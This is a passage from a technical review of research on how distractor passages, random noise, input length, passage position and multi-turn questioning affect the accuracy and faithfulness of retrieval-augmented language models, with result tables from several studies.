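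BLEU doesn't measure whether the replies were faithful to the supplied knowledge. If a damaged triple names the wrong actor for *Nights in Rodanthe*, a model that repeats the name is faithful to the triple but scores lower because its reply differs from the human one. It would score higher by ignoring the triple and using the name Diane Lane from its training. EnCo's advantage on replaced entities could therefore mean that it relied less on the knowledge it received.

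### Whether random passages can help

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported that adding random passages sometimes made answers more accurate. They gave four small language models single questions from Google users, each with a gold passage from Wikipedia, and added either random passages or distractors, which were highly ranked search results that didn't contain the answer. They counted an answer as correct if it included an accepted answer string.

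Distractors lowered accuracy, as expected. With the gold passage right before the question, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 42.8% with one distractor and to 37.8% with 18. One random passage also lowered it, to 48.6%, but with 14 random passages it rose to 58.6%, slightly above the score for the gold passage alone. Four random passages also raised the accuracy of another model, MPT, from 21.5% to 29.3%, while Falcon got worse with random passages. When the gold passage came first, farthest from the question, random passages greatly lowered Llama 2's accuracy.

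The paper's best-known figure, a relative improvement of up to 35%, comes from a different test, which used retrieved passages instead of the gold one. Adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a gain of about 7 percentage points. Adding strings of random words also improved accuracy.

Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in the model's attention, which determines how much weight each part of the input gets. Earlier research had linked very concentrated attention to degenerate output. Adding random passages tripled the entropy of the attention scores, meaning the model spread its attention more evenly, but Cuconasu and colleagues say this doesn't settle the question.

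Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *The Powerless Noise* and found a simpler explanation by examining the models' replies. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain one, and the software cut every reply off at 15 tokens. Many wrong answers were refusals or had been cut short. Llama 3 got only 14.6% right with the gold passage alone, largely because it filled its replies with blanks and placeholder text. Adding random passages made this less common, so accuracy appeared to improve.

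Mazuryk and colleagues then used the format the models expect for chat, dropped the five-token rule and the refusal option, and allowed 100 tokens:

| Accuracy (%) | Original setup: gold only | Original setup: plus 14 random | Revised setup: gold only | Revised setup: plus 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
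| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised setup, random passages slightly lowered every model's accuracy. With a third prompt, they still raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy by about 2 points, so they may help a little in some cases, but there is no good reason to pad a prompt with random text. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and the revised setup wasn't tested with distractors. Some of the harm that Cuconasu and colleagues attributed to distractors may also have come from their prompt.

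### Distractors on the same topic

A distractor still does harm under a different prompt. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading a passage is by giving it to a model without the gold passage and telling the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if it contained no answer. For a question q and an irrelevant passage p, the distracting effect is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

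A score near 1 means the model almost always tries to answer from a passage that can't help. Amiraz and colleagues then paired the gold passage with one weak distractor (scoring below 0.2) or one hard distractor (scoring above 0.8). Hard distractors lowered the accuracy of seven models by about 6 to 11 points. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with hard distractors but lost only 1 point with weak ones. The larger losses reflect unusually misleading passages, which the experimenters chose for that quality.

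One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor described a popular but incorrect belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer.

Newer models that reason at length before answering can also be vulnerable. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added random documents, random chat histories or LLM-written distractors to 11 existing tests. Here are their scores on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts:

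| Correctness score | No noise | Random documents | Random chats | Written distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |

Irrelevant text had little effect on Gemini's score, but distractors cut it by more than half. Of the three, the random chats are closest to a conversational setting, and they lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 15.6 points. But these chats were between other people and chatbots, so they don't show what happens when a user's own earlier topics fill the prompt.

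Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a much smaller model. The drop is in the harmonic mean of 11 scores, which one very low score can pull down, and this model scored 0.8 out of 100 on a shopping-assistant test. Most of the added texts were over 12,000 tokens long, far longer than 14 passages of 100 words combined, which may explain why random text did more harm here. In a separate test, they kept the total length constant and still found that mixing several kinds of noise did more harm than any single kind.

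Results conflict on whether reasoning helps. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) hid two gold documents among 16 distractors. With its "thinking" mode on, Qwen3-8B was as accurate as when it was given only the gold documents. Telling models which two documents to read raised accuracy by up to 11.5 points when those documents came near the end, so the models had often overlooked the evidence. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy when distractors were present. But they sorted a model's answers by length after the fact, and a confused model may write more. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that reasoning can help, at least when the distractors don't make convincing rival claims.

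### False and contradictory passages

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) experimented with conflicting claims in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They used 144 questions whose answers change over time, such as who has won the most Album of the Year awards. They added real pages to the gold documents, including outdated pages and pages that answered a slightly different question, such as which *artist* has won the most. They also made false pages by putting a new date on an old page or changing a name in a gold document.

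| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold documents only | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Plus outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| Plus false pages as well, with web addresses visible | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| The same documents, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

The amount of added text was similar in each condition, so the type of document probably explains most of the difference. Outdated pages are the easiest to handle because a model can pick the page with the newest date. That shortcut didn't work for false pages, and hiding the web addresses, some of which looked obviously suspicious, lowered scores by another 6 to 9 points.

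Some of that last drop may be unavoidable, because even a careful reader might not know which of two pages to believe if they differ only by a single name and neither shows its source. Two people checked 30 of the questions and could identify the right answer each time, but Hu and colleagues accept that some of the others may be ambiguous.

A model may answer from what it learned in training even when a passage contradicts it. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) tested 1,000 cases in which the supplied evidence contradicted an answer the model had given from memory. A basic RAG system hallucinated in 72.1% of them. False pages may have had so much influence in Hu and colleagues' experiment because its questions often concern events after a model's training, for which the model has no old answer.

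*Sieve and Sage* (2026) altered one document in an input that had contained the answer. On medical questions, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% with a conflicting document and to 24.6% with an adversarial one. These percentages match 20, 13 and 14 right answers out of 57, so the sample may be very small. Accuracy often rose when the altered document negated the fact. A model that is given "X did not write this book" and answers "X" has probably relied on matching words or on its memory.

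Most of these experiments give the model a single question, but in a conversation the misleading text can also be the model's own earlier mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) looked at wrong answers that a model repeated when asked again, and found that new evidence corrected them only when it contained the exact answer string. This is a problem for grounded dialogue, where the evidence often supports an answer without stating it in the expected words. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) supplies the same passages with and without the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation, which can separate the influence of that answer from the influence of the passages.

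### Why a faithfulness score can miss the damage

*EvidentialRAG* reports hallucination rates, but the other question-answering experiments above measured correctness. Their results could have been very different if they had measured faithfulness to the supplied text.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly from gold passages. An experimenter then adds a false passage to each question, and the model repeats the false claim in 30 answers. Correctness falls to 70%, but the faithfulness score stays at 1.0 because every answer has a passage that supports it.

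Other kinds of noise do lower the score. In each row below, the model receives the gold sentence about Barry Allen and one added passage, and gives a bad reply.

| Added passage | Reply about Barry Allen's debut | Faithful to the supplied text? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan page that gives November | Showcase #4, November 1956 | Yes |
| True page on Jay Garrick | Flash Comics #1 | No |
| Page that calls November a common mistake | Showcase #4, November 1956 | No |
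| Page about bridges | "The documents don't say" | Depends on how the score treats refusals |

The Jay Garrick error should count as unfaithful, because the page doesn't connect Barry Allen with that issue. The third row resembles the *Smokey and the Bandit II* mistake, where even the distractor didn't support the answer.

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which passage is false, so they can score replies both against the gold knowledge and against everything supplied to the model. If only the first score falls, this shows that the model is faithfully repeating bad information. A company monitoring a live chatbot can calculate only the second score unless someone checks the passages for errors.

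### How well artificial noise represents a search engine's errors

Random passages are the least realistic kind of noise, because a search engine picks pages that resemble the question. Its mistakes are more like the Jay Garrick page. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down, and that reranking made the top ones even more distracting. A better search engine may therefore return fewer irrelevant passages, but ones that are more likely to mislead the language model.

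Passages written by a language model can be less or more distracting than real ones. In the same study, generated passages on a related topic were among the least distracting and real search results were among the most, but for about 48% of questions, the most distracting passage came from a method other than the standard search with reranking. The effect also varies by model. On SealQA, a set of difficult search questions, Lee and colleagues' written distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.6 points, but gpt-oss-120b's by 22.8.

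Replacing random entities, as Wang and colleagues did, imitates some database errors poorly. When a system looks up Jay Garrick instead of Barry Allen, the wrong triples all agree with one another. Random replacements are more likely to conflict with the remaining facts or with the conversation, which gives the model a chance to detect the error.

Controlled experiments also add noise to every question, so they measure how much noise lowers accuracy when it occurs, but not how often it occurs. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is clear. If such evidence lowered accuracy on those questions by 15 points, as much as the mix of outdated and off-target pages did for GPT-5.4-mini, average accuracy would fall by about 4 points (0.25 × 15). This estimate is rough because the two figures come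 from different questions.

In real systems, one bad search result can lead to others. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) studied systems that search repeatedly to answer chemistry questions. Sometimes a system focused on a similar but irrelevant group of chemicals and kept searching for it. Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others. The distractors may not explain the whole gap, because harder questions may cause both the bad searches and the wrong answers. Still, an experiment that adds one fixed passage would miss this kind of error.

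Hu and colleagues came closest to combining control with realism. They took questions that search-equipped models had answered wrongly and ran them again with only the gold documents. If the model now succeeded, they gave it the original search results plus any missing gold documents. They counted failure at this last step as distraction, which was the main source of error for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Real search results can therefore mislead strong models even when the gold documents are included. The method may overstate how often this happens, because it starts from questions the models had already got wrong, and a model whose answers vary from run to run could pass one test and fail the next by chance.

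## Experiments that vary the length of the knowledge

Adding a distractor makes the input longer, so length may cause some of the damage that experiments attribute to distractors. The input can also grow when a search returns a whole article on Barry Allen instead of one sentence, or twenty passages instead of one, or when a user chats for so long that earlier messages fill most of it.

### What changes when the input grows

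More text means more competition for the model's attention. An attention layer gives each token a score, s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over all tokens j.

Suppose the token with the answer scores 8 and every other token scores 0. The answer gets an attention weight of 0.75 among 1,000 other tokens, but 0.09 among 30,000. Real models have many attention layers and can learn to score useful tokens much higher, so longer inputs don't always have this effect.

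Longer inputs can also move the right sentence to a position where the model uses it less well, bring in distractors, and give the model more text to copy. These effects depend on what has grown:

| What grows | Position of the right sentence | Likely distractors | Extra text to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage around the sentence | Possibly deep inside the passage | Related facts, such as Jay Garrick's debut | Mostly on topic |
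| The number of passages | Depends on how the search engine ranked its passage | Near matches from other documents | Often off topic |
| The conversation | Far from the latest message, if it came up early | Earlier topics and the model's own mistakes | The model's earlier replies |

Extra text to copy can raise a faithfulness score while answers get worse, as happened with Qwen 2.5 72B on MTRAG.

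### The position of the right passage

The best-known experiment on position used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models one Wikipedia passage with the answer and 9, 19 or 29 distractors that a search engine had ranked highly. They then moved the right passage to different places in the list. These are the results with 20 passages:

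| Accuracy (%) | No passages | Right passage alone | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

GPT-3.5 was most accurate when the right passage was near the beginning or end of the input, and least accurate when it was in the middle. With the right passage in tenth place, the model did worse than with no passages at all. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied much less with position, but even with the right passage in the best position, it was 16 points lower than with that passage alone.

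The harm from extra passages also depended on the position of the right passage. For a version of GPT-3.5 that accepts longer inputs, going from 10 passages to 30 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the right passage came first and by about 10 points when it was in the middle. When the right passage came first, the first nine distractors lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.9%, a larger drop than the next twenty caused. Random passages lowered accuracy less than distractors did, but accuracy was still lower when the right passage was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end.

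The design of language models may explain part of this curve. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same shape in GPT-2 and Qwen2 models before any training. In these models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first tokens therefore influence everything after them, layer after layer, and the last tokens have a direct path to the output, but tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Chowdhury does not claim that the pattern is impossible to overcome with training.

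Recent models depend much less on position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, with 20 passages and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5 in the original experiment. A gap of 2 points is about ten answers, so it could be chance, although most models did slightly better when the right passage was near either end. Gaps were larger for the smallest model (6.8 points in English for Qwen3-1.7B) and for some models in other languages (6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic). DeepSeek's models became more consistent when they reasoned at length before answering.

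The newer test was also easier, because its other passages were random documents instead of high-ranking search results. The U-shape doesn't appear in every test either. *HELMET* (2024) reports that, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

Position may matter even less in a working RAG system. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten search results for over 60% of questions. A good position makes the model more likely to use the passage there, whether it is relevant or distracting, so the effects largely cancel out. Ordering the passages to exploit the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them.

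### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length by itself in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each of a set of short problems into the evidence and the question, then placed up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. This layout was meant to resemble a long chat in which the user asks about something from the beginning.

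The experiments used three kinds of filler: essays by the programmer Paul Graham, which are irrelevant but readable; blank spaces, which carry almost no information; and masked text, which the model couldn't attend to at all. Masking was the strictest version because the filler couldn't distract the model or take a share of its attention, and only increased the distance between the evidence and the question.

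Accuracy still fell, especially for the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the change in percentage points with about 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Model and filler | Adding three listed numbers | School maths | Multiple-choice questions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
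| GPT-4o, spaces | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0, spaces | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

(The paper also reports a very large drop for a Claude model on one task. But its rows for two other tasks are identical, which suggests a copying error.)

The small models made errors even when they could still retrieve the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama could copy out the evidence and the question without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that x2 equals 100, but its output then stated that it couldn't finish because it didn't have the value of x2.

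When Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence and the question right after it, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, so the distance between evidence and question isn't the only cause. Du and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training on text so far into an input. The unusual format could also contribute, since models rarely see thousands of blank or masked tokens in training.

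These results are good evidence that length alone can harm the performance of small models. The evidence for larger models is weaker, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost little on most tasks and Gemini improved on one. The experiment measured whether answers were correct, not whether a text supported them.

### The number of passages

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the length of the input and the position of the relevant information constant. Models did worse on the questions when there were more documents, possibly because each document brings its own subject and the model has to keep their facts apart.

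In a real search, retrieving more passages also makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) measured both effects on questions from Google users. They tested four language models with two search engines, e5 (which compares meanings) and BM25 (which matches words). With 40 passages, recall was 0.90 for e5 and 0.73 for BM25.

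With e5, accuracy first rose as the number of passages increased, then fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. The decline was steeper with e5 even though it is the better retriever, and the passages it wrongly retrieves explain why.

Jin and colleagues gave models one right passage and a growing number of wrong ones from different sources. Wrong passages retrieved by e5 did more harm than those retrieved by BM25 or chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with high-ranking wrong ones, so a long-input test that uses random filler may overestimate how well a model will do with real search results.

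Accuracy can fall even as the search finds more answers. Suppose that going from 5 passages to 40 raises the chance of including the answer from 0.70 to 0.90, but lowers the chance that the model uses it correctly from 0.85 to 0.65. If the model always fails without the answer, overall success falls from 0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60 to 0.90 × 0.65 ≈ 0.59. These numbers are invented, but Jin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed below recall for every number of passages they tested. Liu and colleagues had already found in 2023 that going from 20 retrieved passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and 1 point for Claude-1.3.

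Jin and colleagues also tried putting the highest-ranked passages at both ends of the input and the lowest-ranked in the middle. With five passages, the order would be first, third, fifth, fourth, second. Reordering made almost no difference with a few passages but consistently helped with many. If Cuconasu and colleagues supplied fewer passages, that may be why they saw no benefit from rearranging them.

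The best number of passages therefore depends on the search engine and the model. Adding more passages can make replies worse, as it did in the experiments by Athanasiou and colleagues and by Shuster and colleagues.

### Faithfulness to long documents

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests faithfulness directly. Each of its 1,719 tasks gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Two language models judge each response. A response fails if it contains one unsupported claim or is too vague to be useful.

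The current version has stricter judges than the original. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give these scores:

| Model | Grounding score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI leaderboards. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early leader scored 83.6% on the original version, but the two scores can't be compared because the judges changed.

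A score of 76% can't be read as a hallucination rate of 24%, because some responses may have failed for vagueness and the judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 responses. GPT-5 rejected 27% of the responses that people had accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17%. Of the responses that people had rejected, GPT-5 accepted about a third and Gemini 2.5 Flash about half (calculated from the reported rates). If the judges made errors at the same rates on every model, a model with only good responses would score about 78%.

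FACTS Grounding also doesn't show whether length causes failures, because the published scores combine documents of all lengths. Its documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long, but the four examples in the paper have only about 900 to 2,100 tokens.

A study that compares lengths is Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, generated documents from a database of invented facts, so that a program could check the answers. Some questions asked about things that weren't in the documents, and any specific answer to these counted as fabricated. The study tested 35 open-weight models, 11 of them at all three lengths. Here are four of the 11, each at its best temperature setting for the measure shown:

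| | Accuracy (%): 32K tokens | 128K | 200K | Fabrication (%): 32K tokens | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.4 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |

All four models became less accurate with longer inputs, but their fabrication rates changed by different amounts. The rate rose only slightly for Qwen3 Next and hardly changed for Qwen3 4B, while GLM 4.6 went from being one of the better models to making up answers to most of the trap questions. At 200K, all 11 models fabricated at least 10% of the time. GLM 4.5, the best model at the shorter lengths, fabricated 1.2% of the time at 32K and 3.2% at 128K but wasn't tested at 200K. Longer inputs also contained more documents, so the number of potential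 distractors increased with length.

Finding facts and reporting that they are missing seem to be separate skills. At 32K tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions about single documents correctly but made up answers to 53% of the trap questions.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) got a very different result with five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The text described 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and inputs ranged from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Across 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text, the models never made up an answer. Their accuracy on facts in the text stayed close to perfect up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. Near the limit of what a model could handle, refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%.

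The two studies used different models, texts and questions, so it isn't clear why only one found fabrication. Eliav's results do show that a long input can make a model less useful without causing fabrication, and a measure that counts only unsupported claims would not detect this.

Tools that detect hallucinations also need testing on long documents. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that the longest document in RAGTruth, a standard benchmark for these tools, has 2,632 tokens. The study therefore built a separate test of 337 examples averaging about 17,500 tokens.

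### Long passages or single sentences

A longer passage is more likely to include the evidence and the context needed to understand it. Reducing CMU_DoG's film documents to single sentences could remove that context. *CHOP* (2026) describes a similar problem in technical documents, where cutting the text at a fixed length separates phrases like "this method" from the method they refer to.

Specific facts are easier to find in short units, because a single date has little influence on the vector of a long article about a character's career. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) identifies this loss of detail as a reason to split documents. Short units also give the model fewer distractors and make the reply easier for a user to check.

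Whether a long input or retrieval works better depends partly on how the evidence is distributed. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that long inputs work better when the evidence is spread across many documents, and that retrieval works better when the evidence is in a few places and the search finds them. For example, a summary of Barry Allen's career needs a long input, but a search for his name could retrieve the one sentence that gives the date of his debut.

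Du and colleagues compared a long input with a short extract from it. They had GPT-4o copy out the relevant parts of a set of documents, then answer from the copied text alone. These are its accuracy scores on two question-answering tests:

| Length of the original input | Test 1: all documents | Test 1: extract | Test 2: all documents | Test 2: extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 90.4 | 92.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
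| 32K tokens | 87.8 | 88.6 | 68.4 | 72.4 |
| 128K tokens | 88.2 | 88.2 | 63.2 | 65.4 |

The extract did at least as well each time, and up to 4 points better. But GPT-4o had read everything before choosing what to copy, an advantage over a search engine that ranks sentences one by one. Some of the gain may also come from having a second step, since the extract helped even at 4K tokens.

Retrieval experiments don't show as clear an advantage for either size. In Meng and Ilvovsky's tests on MTRAG, neither larger nor smaller passages consistently beat the official ones, although the labels are biased towards the official passages.

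A system can use different units of text for searching and writing. For example, it can search for a single sentence, then give the language model the paragraph around it. Many systems already index documents by sentence, paragraph and section at once, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* notes, so that both narrow and broad questions have a suitable match.

### From question answering to conversation

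Most of these experiments used questions with one right answer. A customer's question to a chatbot about a monthly fee is similar, and the reply will fail if the model overlooks the fee in a long document. In open-ended chat, a model that overlooks the middle of an article about Gouda can still give a good, faithful reply using a fact from the beginning, so the position of a fact may matter less.

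Longer replies make faithfulness harder to achieve. If each statement has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a ten-statement reply is fully faithful only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). An experiment that checks only for one short answer doesn't test the other claims in the reply.

A real conversation also differs from the filler in the length experiments. A model can safely ignore essays and blank spaces, but it may need the earlier messages to work out who "he" refers to. Those messages can also contain old topics and wrong answers that mislead it. A long conversation could therefore have a larger effect than the same amount of blank text, or a smaller one if the earlier messages help the model understand the question.

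Shuster and colleagues' comparison of 5 and 25 documents is more direct evidence because it used dialogue, but the extra documents added noise as well as length. An experimenter could isolate the effect of length in dialogue by keeping the last few messages and the gold passage fixed, varying the amount of harmless earlier chat, and having people check the replies against the gold passage.

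## Simulated conversations that reveal a question over several turns

People often type part of a question and add the rest as they go. Katsis and colleagues found that search did much worse after the first turn of a conversation, but the later turns in MTRAG contain different questions, which may be harder. A cleaner test is to ask the same question twice, once complete and once in pieces.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Pranav Handa and Ariful Azad ran this test on RAG systems. They took 750 multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one passage, and tried ten language models with seven search methods and with no search. In total, they simulated 1.5 million conversations.

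### One question in three forms

One of the questions asks when the *Real Housewives* series from the largest city of the state where WEKL transmits started. WEKL is a radio station in Augusta, Georgia, so the user means the Atlanta series, which began on October 7, 2008. Handa and Azad presented each question in three ways:

- Full question: the user asks the whole question in one message.
- All clues in one message: the user wants to know when a certain series started, it is a *Real Housewives* series, it comes from the largest city of a state, and WEKL transmits in that state.
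- One clue per turn: the user sends those four clues in separate messages, and the model replies after each.

GPT-4o-mini split the questions into clues, and people reviewed all 750 sets. The clues never give away an intermediate step, so "Georgia" and "Atlanta" don't appear. GPT-4o-mini also played the user, rewording each clue to fit the conversation.

The system ran a new search at every turn, using either all the user's messages so far or only the latest one. In a sample conversation with Llama 3.3 70B, it used only the latest. The opening message and the clue about the largest city contained no names, and both searches returned the same irrelevant pages. The message naming *Real Housewives* returned pages about the New York and Atlanta series, and the model guessed New York. When the user finally mentioned WEKL, the search found the station, and the model gave the right date.

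Each conversation's score is the F1 word overlap between the reference answer and the model's *best* attempt, so the New York guess didn't lower the score. A model can make several attempts when the clues arrive one at a time but only one when they arrive together. The scoring therefore probably understates the harm from spreading a question over several turns.

### Loss from rewording and loss from spreading the clues

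With all the user's messages in the search query, the average score fell by 5.1 points out of 100, or 11.7%, between the full question and one clue per turn. With only the latest message, it fell by 7.1 points, or 16.3%. The version with all clues in one message splits this loss into two parts:

total loss = (full question − all clues in one message) + (all clues in one message − one clue per turn).

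The first bracket measures the loss from rewording the question, and the second measures the loss from spreading the clues over turns. In the table, a negative loss is a gain, and every column except the last uses queries that contain all the user's messages.

| Search method | Score with full question | Lost to rewording | Lost to spreading | Total loss | Total loss, latest message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
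| BM25 (matches words) | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Dense (compares vectors) | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| RAPTOR (passages and summaries) | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| HippoRAG2 (graph) | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| HippoRAG (graph) | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| LightRAG (graph) | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| ToG-2 (graph) | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | |

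Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points and spreading the clues over several turns raised them by 0.6 (calculated from the table). On average, then, the loss was already there when the user sent every clue at once, so it did not come from a failure to follow the conversation. Spreading the clues does make the task harder, as the results without search show, but it also gives the system more searches and more attempts at an answer, which can make up for the difficulty.

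The clearest case is BM25, whose recall@5 fell from 45.6 to 18.6 through rewording alone, even though the clues kept the names in the question. This is probably because BM25 favours rare words, and phrases such as "I'm trying to find out" are rare in an encyclopedia. When the clues arrived one at a time, the searches from all turns combined found 35.3% of the supporting passages, recovering part of the loss.

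HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 lost little to rewording. All three use a language model to pick out names or keywords before the search, which removes most of the chatty wording. Handa and Azad left out query rewriting, which many real systems use. A good rewriter might prevent much of the loss, so these results may overstate the problem for systems with one.

### When the search finds all the evidence

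To test whether bad searches caused the whole loss, Handa and Azad paired conversations that used the same question, model and search method, and kept only the pairs in which both conversations had retrieved every supporting passage. This left 54,876 pairs, 24.4% of those eligible. Models still scored 11.6 points lower when given one clue per turn (62.1) than when given the full question (73.7).

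Better search alone therefore wouldn't close the gap. The gap is larger than the overall loss of 5.1 points partly because scores have more room to fall when the model has all the evidence. When the search fails on both versions, both tend to score badly, which hides the difference between them.

The gap varies by model. Gemma 4 31B lost 4.0 points, while Qwen3-14B lost 19.0. The loss also seems larger on harder questions, at 22.5 points for those that need three facts. For questions that need four, only 0.5% of pairs had complete evidence, too few for a reliable estimate.

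As the paper defines the set-up, the model's input at each turn contains the conversation so far and only the passages from the latest search, so the result doesn't prove that the models had all the evidence and failed to combine it. In the *Real Housewives* conversation, the last search returned pages about WEKL and the United States, none about the series. The model could still give the date because one of its earlier replies had mentioned it.

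This matters most when the query is only the latest message. In that case, the searches from all turns found 61.0% of the supporting passages on average, compared with 56.7% for the full question and 43.2% for the last search alone. With all messages in the query, as in Handa and Azad's paired test, the difference was much smaller (55.8% for all turns and 51.3% for the last). Missing passages are therefore unlikely to explain the whole 11.6 points. The vaguer wording, the distractors and the model's wrong guesses may all contribute. Rerunning the test with earlier passages kept in the input would show how much each system loses by discarding them.

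### Differences between runs

Handa and Azad ran each question five times and measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. With search, this gap rose from 13.4 points when systems received the full question at once to 19.7 when they received one clue per turn. The 90th percentile fell by only 1.9 points, while the 10th fell by 8.2. Scores dropped mainly in the worst runs, so someone who tried a system once or twice could easily miss the problem.

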